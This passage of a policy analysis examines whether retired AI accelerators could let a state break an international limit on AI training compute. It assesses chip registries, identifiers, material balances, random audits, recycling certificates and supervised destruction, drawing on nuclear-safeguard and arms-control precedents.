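The usual reason for ignoring old accelerators is that newer ones quickly surpass them. Epoch AI finds that about four years after Nvidia introduces a new generation of chips, the earlier generations fall below half of the total installed computing power of Nvidia chips. The think tank IFP reports that companies have used past generations for frontier training for roughly four years. In the middle case, chips retire after six to eight years, so nearly all of them have passed the four-year mark before they reach the secondhand market.

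This argument holds in an open race. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued until mid-2030, a leading run would take 3,125 times as much compute as Grok 4. A state that had gathered 5 percent of the retired pool could complete only one training run the size of Grok 4's each year. Growth may well slow before then, partly because companies cannot keep lengthening their runs. But even if training compute only doubled each year, a leading run in mid-2030 would take 32 times as much compute as Grok 4.

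A model of that size would also not be rare. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A state in an open race would get more from renting new chips or using a company's model than from a warehouse of A100s.

If an agreement froze the scale of frontier training runs, old chips would no longer fall further behind each year, and a program could make up for slow hardware by training for longer. The 9,600 A100s would still need 15 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, but a program with 10,000 H100e of old chips would need about five years.

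How much a violation matters depends on where the freeze sets its limit. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, Core 4's lot could provide eight times the permitted compute in 90 days. But the state would probably gain little, because with current methods the result would resemble models that anyone can already download. Training gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that their limit is below the level they expect to be dangerous. They set it low because nobody can say in advance how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms would gradually shrink any safety margin.

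Research papers also suggest that old chips remain useful for the experiments that support a large training run. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, almost unchanged from the year before. The H100 and H200 together had 9,823 mentions, and V100 mentions fell 34 percent. Most of the papers probably describe small models, so the count is weak evidence about large-scale training. It does show that a team with A100s could draw on much published work that used the same hardware.

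Old chips also fall behind new ones more slowly in memory than in arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the size and speed of memory in Nvidia's data-center chips double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A six-year-old chip therefore has about 30 percent of a new chip's memory size and speed but about 6 percent of its 16-bit arithmetic speed, so it is less outdated for much inference than for training.

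### How fast algorithms lower the requirement

The obsolescence argument weakens further if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, taken from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to an annual reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

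The choice of rate makes a large difference to old hardware. The time until a cluster could match Grok 4 with a one-year run is

years of waiting = ln(compute needed now ÷ compute available in one year) ÷ ln(annual reduction factor),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table applies this before downtime. The 1.2 in its first row is an assumed rate for a research ban that mostly works.

| Annual reduction factor | 9,600 A100s | 400 A100s |
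|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 years | 32 years |
| 1.8 | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 5.3 | 1.6 years | 3.5 years |

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, having 24 times as many chips saves only about three years. A research ban that cut the factor to 1.2 would delay the smaller cluster by 27 years. If the factor stayed at 3 without such a ban, the 16 H100e limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have to fall to about 0.6 H100e, or fewer than two A100s, within three years to give the same protection.

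Researchers disagree about whether a single annual rate is meaningful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the earlier estimates imply for 2012 to 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain by testing individual innovations on small models and adding results from other papers. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, a program with a few hundred old chips would probably gain less from new algorithms than the table suggests.

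Other evidence suggests that methods matter a great deal at the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, though diminishing returns from larger runs could also explain the result. Epoch AI also reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level. That range reflects cheaper hardware and competition as well as better algorithms, so it does not show how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

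Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits, and lower them when a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier ones. The panel could do that only after someone had published or declared such a model, so it could not respond to a method that a covert program kept secret.

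However, such a program would have to use some of its compute to make its own discoveries. If it divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, only a tenth would be left for the final training run. At a factor of 3 per year, that would add about two years to each waiting time in the table.

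## How a registry would record old chips and follow them through resale

A few hundred old accelerators are enough to break the stricter limits, so inspectors would need to notice when even a small batch goes missing. A chip registry could help, as long as every chip has an entry that is updated at each sale. No international registry of this kind exists, and *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* describes the idea as widely discussed but little researched.

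### What an entry contains

The table shows what an entry for one A100 might look like. It combines details from several proposals.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and capacity | A100, 40 GB, 0.315 H100e |
| Processor identifier | Number stored in the chip itself |
| Board and server | Serial numbers of both, and the chip's slot in the server |
| Owner | Registered company and its parent |
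| Location | Data center, room and rack |
| Condition | Working, faulty or under repair |
| Status | In service, in storage, in transit or destroyed |
| History | Dates of earlier transfers, repairs and inspections |

The condition and status fields matter most for retired hardware. Under the rule Scher and colleagues propose, a faulty A100 that a company has written off and left in a storeroom would still count for its full 0.315 H100e, and its entry would stay open until its destruction was certified.

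### Following a chip through a sale

Suppose a cloud company retires fifty servers, each with eight A100s, and sells them to a university. One of the 400 chips sits in the third slot of the seventeenth server.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments notify the agreement's technical body at least 14 days before anyone moves chips, so that it can send an observer. For the notice, the cloud company lists the identifiers of all 400 chips, not just those of the fifty servers, along with the buyer, the destination and the shipping date.

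The national authority then decides whether to approve the sale. It checks who controls the buyer and adds the 126 H100e to whatever the buyer already owns. The total is above the draft's limit of 16 H100e, so the servers must go to a monitored site.

On the shipping date, staff scan the servers and an inspector seals the crates. The chips' status changes to "in transit", but the cloud company remains responsible for them. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, though only in those under investigation, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). Treaty inspectors could openly do the same with every large shipment. Someone would still have to check what is inside each crate, because a tracker only shows where the crate went.

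When the crates arrive, the university reads the identifiers again and reports them. If the two lists match, the university becomes responsible for the chips. If no report arrives by the due date, the authority knows which 400 chips to look for and who had them last.

An inspector can later visit and check some of the chips by hand. If someone had replaced 20 of the 400, a random check of 60 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one replacement. After the visit, the entry for the chip in the seventeenth server shows its new owner, its new location and the inspection date.

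Many sales go through a dealer, which doubles the number of transfers and requires the dealer's warehouse to be a registered site too. If the dealer sells the servers to fifty different buyers, one each, the authority has to check fifty small purchases of about 2.5 H100e each.

### What identifies a chip

All of these steps depend on telling one A100 from another. The serial number printed on the board is the easiest identifier to read, but a forger can easily replace the label. With one command, Nvidia's software can list the stored serial number and a separate processor identifier for every accelerator in a server, so a technician could read all 400 in a day. A server that has been tampered with could display false numbers, so inspectors would want to start it with their own software.

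The blogger nacicankaya's post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a more durable number, the electronic chip ID, which a factory writes into each processor's silicon by permanently altering tiny fuses. It typically gives the production batch, the wafer (the silicon disc the factory cut the processor from) and the position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Changing it to a chosen number would take specialized laboratory equipment and probably leave traces.

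A cryptographic key is the only one of these identifiers that works well at a distance. The chip holds a secret key, and the manufacturer publishes the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copied the serial number could not produce the signature.

The delay before the reply also limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip must be under 1,500 kilometers and the chip less than 750 kilometers away. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key could reply from somewhere else.

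| Identifier | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identifiers that Nvidia's software can read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic chip ID | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Key for proving identity remotely | No | Limited preview only | Yes |

The key is therefore missing from most of the chips that will retire first. It is also less useful for retired hardware in general, because a chip in a crate has no power and cannot respond to a query. Inspectors at a warehouse would need a test bench to power the chips, and a badly damaged chip might not respond even then.

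*OHGOOD*, a proposal for an organization that would track AI chips, argues that governments should start with the identifiers that chips already have. Even imperfect identifiers make cheating harder, because a forger needs more helpers and has more chances to make a mistake. Governments have little alternative for V100s and A100s, because many would be sold before better identifiers were ready.

### Repairs and moved parts

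A repair can separate these identifiers. The serial number, both printed and stored, belongs to the board, while the electronic chip ID and any key belong to the processor. If a workshop moves a working A100 processor to a replacement board, the processor keeps its chip ID but appears under a different serial number.

If a repair shop moved a processor to a new board, a registry that identified chips by board number would still list the old board, which no longer held a working processor, and might have no entry for the new one. The registry should identify each chip by its processor and list the board as a part that can change. The repair shop would report both board numbers and keep the old board until someone had inspected it.

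The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban unapproved salvage, so a shop that repairs 500 chips a month would need either a permit for each one or a general license with regular audits. An audit would compare the chips that entered the shop with those that left and those still there.

### How the proposals differ

Many later designs build on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) by Yonadav Shavit. He proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's declared training runs. *OHGOOD* explains that the scheme also needs a directory of chip owners, since a developer could otherwise leave some of its chips undeclared. V100s and A100s were not built to save these snapshots, so the directory is the part of his plan that applies most directly to them.

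Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips after a first count, using either cameras and visits or keys that prove the chips' location. Cameras work with hardware of any age, but a chip leaves their view when it is sold, so inspectors have to follow it until it is under another camera.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on activities that use thousands of chips for several months. It separates checking what declared data centers do from confirming that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A registry is mainly useful for the second task. A dealer with 400 A100s would be below the scale the paper concentrates on, although well above the 16 H100e limit.

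Scher and colleagues rely on consolidating chips. Large data centers would stay in place and be monitored, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. The draft does not require registration of every loose chip. According to notes on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, which publishes a version of the draft, the drafters expect few chips to be missing once inspectors have cataloged the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report new clusters. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above 1 H100e.

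That expectation is less reliable for retired hardware, because dealers break up clusters. A sale of three A100s comes to 0.95 H100e, just below the level governments would try to monitor. Someone could assemble a new cluster from many such purchases, and each seller would see only one. The notes' stricter alternative of registering every chip and sale seems better suited to old chips.

Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, would also concentrate chips at inspected sites. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* calls these sites "whitesites" and reports that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. It also reports that the plan assumes about ten years will pass before untrackable computing hardware becomes practical. The plan aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, which is more realistic than 100 percent, but the rest could be mostly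 old chips, since they are the hardest to find.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a gradual approach that starts with unique identifiers and a registry, then adds records of each change of custody and random audits, and finally adds security features on the chips. All but the last stage could apply to old hardware. However, the proposal is aimed at state-of-the-art chips, which will not include the A100 by the time a registry opens.

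Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations; the exception is the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

### The first inventory

Inspectors could register new chips at the factory. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. But inspectors would have to find older chips such as V100s and A100s wherever their owners have taken them.

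A registry could start with Nvidia's sales records, but many of them list only a company that resold the chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete Nvidia servers made up only about 20 percent of the company's data-center revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro built most of the other chips into servers and sold those. To find the first user of an A100, an investigator may need records from Nvidia, the server maker and a distributor, and some of those companies may have closed or discarded their files.

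"If Anyone Builds It" suggests that governments require owners to report clusters above 16 H100e, examine distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who build data centers. An owner reporting 400 A100s would also report how many it had sold and to whom. The authority could then look for those chips in the buyers' reports.

Outsiders know least about chip owners other than the largest cloud companies. These include dozens of smaller cloud firms, companies that buy their own hardware, national AI projects and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country the chips are in. Its separate survey of large data centers, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, had located only 15 percent of the world's AI chips.

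If Anyone Builds It discusses a staged inventory in which owners declare data centers above 100,000 H100 equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller sites later. This order matches what intelligence agencies can find quickly, but according to its notes, a longer process gives states more time to hide chips. Used hardware would be counted near the end because it tends to sit in small lots with dealers and repair shops. Inspectors could reduce the risk of concealment by freezing sales of old chips until the count was complete.

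Starting the registry early would help more than rolling it out quickly, because large companies still hold most A100s and H100s and know what they own. By the end of 2030, inspectors would have to look for many of those chips among brokers' customers.

### The material balance

Once the inventory is complete, inspectors need to know whether it includes everything. They can compare it with a material balance:

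unaccounted-for chips = chips produced − chips found in inventory − chips verified as destroyed.

The shipment estimates used for the retirement forecast total about 1,467,000 A100s and A800s (the Chinese version of the A100), including 450,000 assumed for 2020 and 2021. If inspectors found 1,380,000 of these chips and verified the destruction of another 40,000, then 47,000 would remain unaccounted for, or about 14,800 H100e.

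A gap of 47,000 chips would not prove that anyone had hidden them. Some owners might have thrown chips away before the agreement, and the production figure might be wrong. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a single quarter's A100 shipments is 121,000 chips wide, more than twice the gap. An investigator who relied on such estimates could not tell a hidden stockpile from an error in the total.

Manufacturers' own records would be a far better source for registering old chips. The blogger nacicankaya infers from normal factory practice that TSMC almost certainly has a list of every processor it has made, with its chip ID. He proposes that TSMC publish a short code calculated from the list, but not the list itself. If anyone later altered an entry, the code calculated from the list would no longer match the published one. He argues that TSMC should do this soon, before a dispute gives anyone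 a reason to tamper with the records.

Such a list would still need work, because some processors fail their tests and never become accelerators, and Nvidia also sells the A100's processor in a slower product, the A30. Since each chip ID gives a wafer and a position on it, inspectors who found several A100s from one wafer could also ask what had happened to the others.

For a single country, inspectors would run the balance over a period:

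expected chips = chips at the last count + chips produced or imported − chips exported − chips verified as destroyed.

Smuggling makes it difficult to do this calculation for China. The 90 percent range for capacity smuggled there through 2025 spans 1.3 million H100e, more than the 1.12 million H100e that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese owners in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use. Inspectors would therefore have no reliable expected total to compare with China's declaration.

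### What the 20.2 million figure includes

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's world total to specific companies and another 1.12 million to China, so the total might look like an inventory.

Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) measures the cumulative computing power of chips sold in recent years, so it includes an A100 that shipped in 2022 even if its owner has since scrapped it. The total omits V100s and the earliest A100s. The 450,000 A100s assumed to have shipped before 2022 would add about 142,000 H100e. In a material balance, the total should therefore be entered as an incomplete estimate of chips produced, not as chips found.

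Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among large buyers by each buyer's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue, so the 15.7 million is not a count of located chips either. Microsoft, for example, accounts for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so Epoch AI assigns it a similar share of the chips. This is a sensible way to compare companies, but an inspector could not use it to check whether a particular A100 is still in a Microsoft data center.

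A 1 percent error in counting a stock of 20.2 million H100e is 202,000 H100e, equal to about 640,000 A100s. At 35 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, four times the compute used to train Grok 4. Meeting Plan A's 98.5 percent target would still leave 303,000 H100e of that stock untracked.

Errors of this size are easy to make. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that outdated figures for Oracle had inflated its world total by around one million H100e, five times the 1 percent error. Its estimate of Blackwell shipments through October 2025 is about 460,000 chips below Nvidia's figure, a difference of more than a million H100e. Epoch AI publishes its methods and corrections. Either discrepancy matters little for studying the growth of computing power, but would be too large for an inspector to tolerate.

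### What random checks can find

Inspectors cannot examine a million chips by hand, but they can learn a great deal from a random sample. If a share p of the entries is false and inspectors check n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how small a share of false entries the inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the registry. The next table applies this to a registry of 1,467,000 A100s.

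| False entries | Share of registry | Capacity | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,670 | 1% | 4,600 H100e | About 300 |
| 1,467 | 0.1% | 460 H100e | About 3,000 |
| 147 | 0.01% | 46 H100e | About 30,000 |
| 51 | 0.003% | 16 H100e | About 84,000 |

Sampling can therefore catch large-scale fraud, but it is poor at enforcing a limit as low as 16 H100e. A few hundred checks would deter a state from inventing thousands of entries to cover chips it had moved elsewhere. To catch 51 false A100 entries, inspectors would have to examine about one in 17 A100s.

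The formula also assumes that inspectors choose chips independently from the whole registry. To save on travel, they might prefer to check 100 chips at each of three sites. If all the false entries were at one site out of 100, the inspectors would have only a 3 percent chance of visiting it, despite making the same 300 checks. They also have to make sure an owner can't show them the same chips at two sites, which is another reason to read the chip IDs.

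Honest mistakes would also make deliberately false entries harder to detect. If 1 percent of entries contain typing errors, inspectors who check 300 entries will find three errors on average. If another 0.1 percent of entries are deliberately false, the average rises only to 3.3. Inspectors would have to follow up each mismatch until they found the chip, so a registry with many careless errors could keep them busy for months.

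Sampling a registry cannot reveal chips that were never entered in it. Suppose a state owns 100,000 A100s and accurately declares 90,000. Inspectors could check all 90,000 entries without finding an error, while the other 10,000 chips gave a covert program about 3,150 H100e. To notice the undeclared chips, inspectors would need an independent figure for how many A100s had entered the country, a tip from someone involved, or a way to detect the hidden site.

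### Lessons from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problems for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates a material balance for plutonium and enriched uranium, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

Even governments with strong reasons to keep good records have had large gaps in them. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the US Department of Energy reported that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 metric tons of plutonium and could not account for 2.8 tons, which is 2.5 percent of the total and 350 times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. The department blamed such differences mainly on measurement and recording problems. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and early instruments measured it poorly.

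Chips are easier to account for than bulk material because inspectors can count them, but items that can be counted, such as nuclear fuel rods, still get lost. In 2000, the operator of the Millstone power station in Connecticut discovered that two used fuel rods were missing. Workers had removed them from their fuel assembly in the 1970s and stored them separately, and the plant later lost track of them. Investigators concluded that the rods had probably gone to a waste site by mistake, but nobody found them. A registry could lose track of an accelerator in much the same way after a workshop removes it from a registered server.

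The IAEA has also learned how hard it is to confirm a country's first declaration. When South Africa opened its nuclear program to inspection in the early 1990s, the agency compared years of factory operating records with the uranium the country declared. South Africa cooperated, and inspectors eventually found no sign that its declaration was incomplete. North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium in 1992, but laboratory tests of samples suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused to let inspectors visit two sites that might have resolved the discrepancy. A used A100 offers no comparable physical evidence of how many others its owner has, so chip inspectors would depend more on records.

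Inspectors who check only what a state declares can miss a secret program. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program, partly at the same research center the inspectors were visiting. The IAEA later gained broader powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that accept a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Chip inspectors would need similar powers from the start.

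### Lessons from radioactive sources

The US registry of radioactive sources works more like a chip registry would. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use these sources to treat cancer, sterilize equipment and inspect welds. Since 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the National Source Tracking System, which lists the more dangerous sources by maker, model and serial number. Sellers and buyers must each report a transfer by the end of the next business day, and owners check their records against the system once a year.

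This shows that a registry can handle thousands of transfers between private owners. But the system relies on reports, so if someone steals a source, its entry stays the same until the owner notices and reports the loss. A chip that disappeared from a storeroom just after an annual check could likewise go unnoticed for almost a year.

The tracking system for radioactive sources covers the two most dangerous of five categories, and its largest known weakness is just below that threshold. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. Its staff used forged licenses to order sources from two companies. Each order was too small to be tracked, but the combined amount could have reached the tracked level. The sellers shipped the material, and the investigators refused the deliveries.

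An agreement that monitored only clusters above 16 H100e would have the same weakness. A seller can check the size of its own sale, but only an authority that also records small sales can total one buyer's purchases from several dealers.

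## Whether recycling and destruction can be verified

A false report of destruction would permanently remove a working chip from the registry, because inspectors stop looking for a chip once it is reported destroyed. When a chip is sold, they can still ask the new owner where it is. The usual evidence of destruction today is a document written by the recycler itself.

### How recyclers handle accelerators

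A working part is normally worth more than the metal in it, so recyclers tend to shred equipment only when they can't sell it. Electronics360's *Data centers and the new recycling economy* (2026) relies largely on one recycling company, Re-Teck, which reports that AI processors retired from training often move to inference, scientific computing and university laboratories. Many come from servers that are hard to resell whole because of their unusual power and cooling needs, so a recycler may remove the parts that fit other machines.

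Some recyclers remove individual chips from circuit boards. *Chip harvesting company sees promise in robotics* (Paben, 2023) describes a Texas company that does this with robots. I-Connect007's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* notes that old parts can be valuable because distributors may no longer stock components more than ten years old, and a single part can sometimes save a large industrial machine from scrap. Neither article is about accelerators, but the Chinese shops that repair A100s also need spare parts.

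The rest goes into a shredder. Magnets and other equipment sort the fragments, and a smelter recovers copper, gold and other metals from the circuit-board material. A shredder usually destroys the serial numbers, and after smelting nobody can tell that the metal came from an accelerator. Inspectors therefore have to identify each chip before it reaches the shredder.

### What the certificates cover

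A certificate of destruction is a recycler's statement that it made particular items permanently unusable. A certification such as R2 doesn't prove that statement is true, because it covers the company's general practices.

| Certification | Run by | Main subject | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | SERI, a nonprofit | Reuse, recycling, data security and the choice of later recyclers | Independent certification bodies, overseen by accreditation bodies |
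| e-Stewards | Basel Action Network, an environmental group | Similar practices, with strict limits on exporting hazardous waste | Independent certification bodies, plus unannounced inspections and GPS trackers |
| NAID AAA | i-SIGMA, a trade association | Secure destruction of data on paper, drives and other media | i-SIGMA's auditors, sometimes without notice |

These audits cover more than paperwork. SERI's *Advisory 24 Remote Transition Audit* requires evidence that a facility follows its policies, and makes certification bodies responsible for verifying this. But auditors examine a facility's general practices and don't track each accelerator until it is recycled or destroyed.

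NAID AAA is the certification that focuses most on destruction, and e-Stewards requires its members to hold it, but its standards are about data. A recycler could shred every drive in a server, satisfy the customer's data-security rules and lawfully resell the eight A100s, which hold no data once unplugged.

Checks also weaken as equipment moves from one recycler to the next. An R2 facility must vet the companies that receive its material, but SERI's *Highlights Sheet 2021* (2021) allows it to stop tracking at the first one that is also R2-certified. If 400 A100s passed through two certified recyclers, the first wouldn't have to find out what the second did with them. Uncertified companies face additional requirements. Those that repair or broker equipment for an R2 facility, for example, need a certified quality-management system, according to NSF's *R2v3 certification transition*. Recycling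 Today's *SERI issues reminder on downstream audit process* reports that SERI has found some facilities trying to approve such companies without completing the transparency requirements.

The Basel Action Network argued in Resource Recycling (2016) that audits monitor activity inside a facility well but can miss a shipment that leaves from elsewhere or at night. It responded by hiding GPS trackers in used equipment. According to Recycling Today, e-Stewards sent trackers to randomly chosen members and made unannounced inspections in 2021 and 2022, and reported that 18 companies had passed. A tracker in an accelerator could expose a recycler that shipped the whole board abroad, but it would not show whether someone had removed the processor before shredding the rest, including the tracker.

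### Goods that escaped destruction

Apple hired the recycler GEEP Canada in 2014 to destroy used devices within 45 days of receiving them. Resource Recycling (2020), which obtained the court records, reports that Apple logged the serial numbers of about 576,000 iPhones, iPads and watches that it sent between 2015 and 2017. During an audit, Apple found that nearly 100,000 of them had connected to mobile networks in China, which showed they were still intact. ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* puts the number at 103,845, or 18 percent of what Apple sent.

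Apple alleges that GEEP's staff moved devices out of view of the cameras, altered records to account for the missing weight and labeled outgoing shipments as copper bearings. It also claims that GEEP issued certificates of destruction for devices it had resold. GEEP acknowledged the resale but blamed three former employees, who it said had falsified the documents without its knowledge. Whoever was responsible, the cameras, weight records and certificates all failed because the same people could interfere with all three.

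Apple caught the scheme by comparing its own list of serial numbers with evidence from outside the recycler. It suspected that the true number of resold devices was higher, because it could not detect iPads without a cellular connection. Inspectors would have the same problem with a resold A100, which could run for years in a hidden data center without contacting any network they could see.

Morgan Stanley's wealth-management firm lost track of its equipment through carelessness. It hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to retire thousands of hard drives and servers. The SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022) reports that the movers sold thousands of devices to another company, and that the devices eventually appeared on an internet auction site, some with customer data still on them. An Oklahoma computer consultant who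 had bought some of the drives found the data and wrote to the firm in 2017. The firm never recovered most of the devices.

In a separate program to replace office servers, the firm compared its records and found that 42 servers were missing. A registry could be used to find missing accelerators in the same way, but it would not show where they had gone. The consultant's discovery would be harder to repeat with accelerators, because a used one holds no customer files to alert its buyer.

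The American military has had trouble destroying its surplus equipment. The Department of Defense assigns codes to its equipment, and some codes require it to destroy items it no longer needs. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2006) describes how investigators posed as private buyers and bought such items from the department's sales contractor. One mixed lot of 591 items included 82 microcircuits that the department should have destroyed, but the advertisement listed only 12 of them. A timing unit that originally cost $343,695 sold for $65. It was listed as unserviceable but appeared to work. In about eight months, the contractor sold at least 2,669 sensitive items to 79 or more buyers.

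The investigators also posed as employees of a defense contractor and collected $1.1 million worth of equipment from two surplus warehouses, whose staff helped them load their van. Two of the items were pocket organizers with tags certifying that their hard drives had been removed, although the organizers never had hard drives.

Someone at the real contractor soon noticed requisitions that his company had not made, and called the investigators. A chip registry could add a similar check by notifying owners of every transaction in their name. That would help against thieves and dishonest employees, but not against a government that controlled the owner.

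### Which parts have to be destroyed

A repair shop can reuse an A100's heat sink and the power components and connectors on its circuit board. The memory is harder to reuse because the manufacturer bonds it into the same package as the processor.

Broken accelerators can therefore still be a source of computing capacity. Suppose that 200 of 400 broken A100s have working processors on faulty boards, and the other 200 have dead processors on working boards. A skilled workshop could move the working processors onto the working boards and recover up to 200 accelerators, or 63 H100e.

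Inspectors need to see the processor package destroyed, because the number of working A100 processors limits how many working A100s a state can have. Crushing only the boards would leave the processor, the most valuable part, intact. The boards still matter, since they could help keep hidden accelerators running.

A processor is easy to break beyond repair because its fragments can't do useful arithmetic. Storage chips are harder to destroy safely because even a small fragment may hold readable data, and American rules for classified solid-state drives call for particles no larger than 2 millimeters. The A100's processor covers 826 square millimeters, about the size of a large postage stamp, and cracking it into several pieces would make it permanently useless. Erasing the accelerator's software or cutting its power connections would not be enough, because a workshop could reverse the damage.

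### The rule in the draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues counts decommissioned chips as functional until their destruction is certified. Owners must destroy them under oversight, use an approved method, and submit a destruction certificate, and they may not salvage or resell any component without permission. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an unwritten annex, so the draft doesn't specify which parts to destroy or how finely to break them.

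An agreement that limits chips has reason to forbid people from destroying them. Without that rule, an owner who couldn't produce a chip could claim to have shredded it the year before, and inspectors would have no way to check.

The rule gives owners a reason to hand over their broken hardware. A university with 60 broken A100s in a storeroom would be counted as having 18.9 H100e, above the draft's limit of 16, and would have to move the chips to a monitored site or arrange for their destruction. This burdens owners who have done nothing wrong, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price.

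Companies may object to letting foreign inspectors handle their equipment. Accelerators are less likely than storage drives to expose company secrets, since an unpowered accelerator no longer holds the model or data it was working on. Inspectors could also examine the equipment in a separate building, without entering the data center.

### A procedure for destroying chips

The table turns the rule into a procedure for 400 A100s.

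| Step | What happens | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Inspectors read each processor's electronic chip ID and match it to the registry | Substituting a cheaper or unregistered chip |
| Test | Technicians try to run each chip and record any fault | Reporting working chips as failed |
| Witness | Inspectors keep the chips in sight, or under seals and cameras, until destruction | Swapping chips after the identity check |
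| Destroy | An operator breaks every processor package by an approved method | Repairing the processor or moving it to another board |
| Check the residue | Inspectors search the debris, the machine and its bins for intact processors | Processors that came through the machine whole |
| Close the entry | Inspectors and the owner sign a record of the chip IDs, method and date | Using the same chip to close two entries, or reusing its identity later |

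Testing chips before they are crushed shows whether the owner has reported failures honestly. The test isn't needed to prove that a chip is gone, because crushing leaves any A100 unusable, working or not. If many "failed" chips turn out to work, inspectors should ask what happened to the others the owner reported as failed.

A chip should be destroyed as soon as possible after its ID is read. GEEP had up to 45 days to process each device, which left plenty of time for some to go missing. Inspectors could avoid most of that risk by standing beside the destruction machine, reading each chip's ID there, and watching the chip go straight in.

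Weighing the debris would be a poor way to check that every processor was destroyed. An A100's bare processor contains at most about 1.5 grams of silicon, so if 20 were missing, a batch weighing hundreds of kilograms would be short at most about 30 grams of silicon. Inspectors who arrived after the shredding could confirm that someone had destroyed electronics, but not that the debris came from 400 A100s.

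Some chips will be too badly burned for anyone to read their IDs. Inspectors could check the board's serial number and the history of the server it came from, but the board might no longer carry its original processor. The registry should list such chips separately from those that inspectors have identified. Otherwise, a growing number of doubtful cases could go unnoticed among the confirmed ones.

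Supervising the destruction of retired chips would be manageable. In the middle case of the retirement forecast, owners retire about 1.4 million A100s and H100s by 2030 without releasing them in working order. If one inspector could process 400 chips a day, destroying them all would take about 3,500 inspector-days, or roughly 16 inspectors working for a year. Travel, repairs and pairing inspectors from rival countries could multiply that several times, but the program would still not be large by arms-control standards.

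### Tanks and nuclear waste

Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact used a similar procedure under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. They destroyed or converted more than 50,000 of these weapons by the end of 1995. Each state announced where and when it would do the work, and other parties could send inspectors to watch. The inspectors could record serial numbers or mark the equipment beforehand, then check them afterward.

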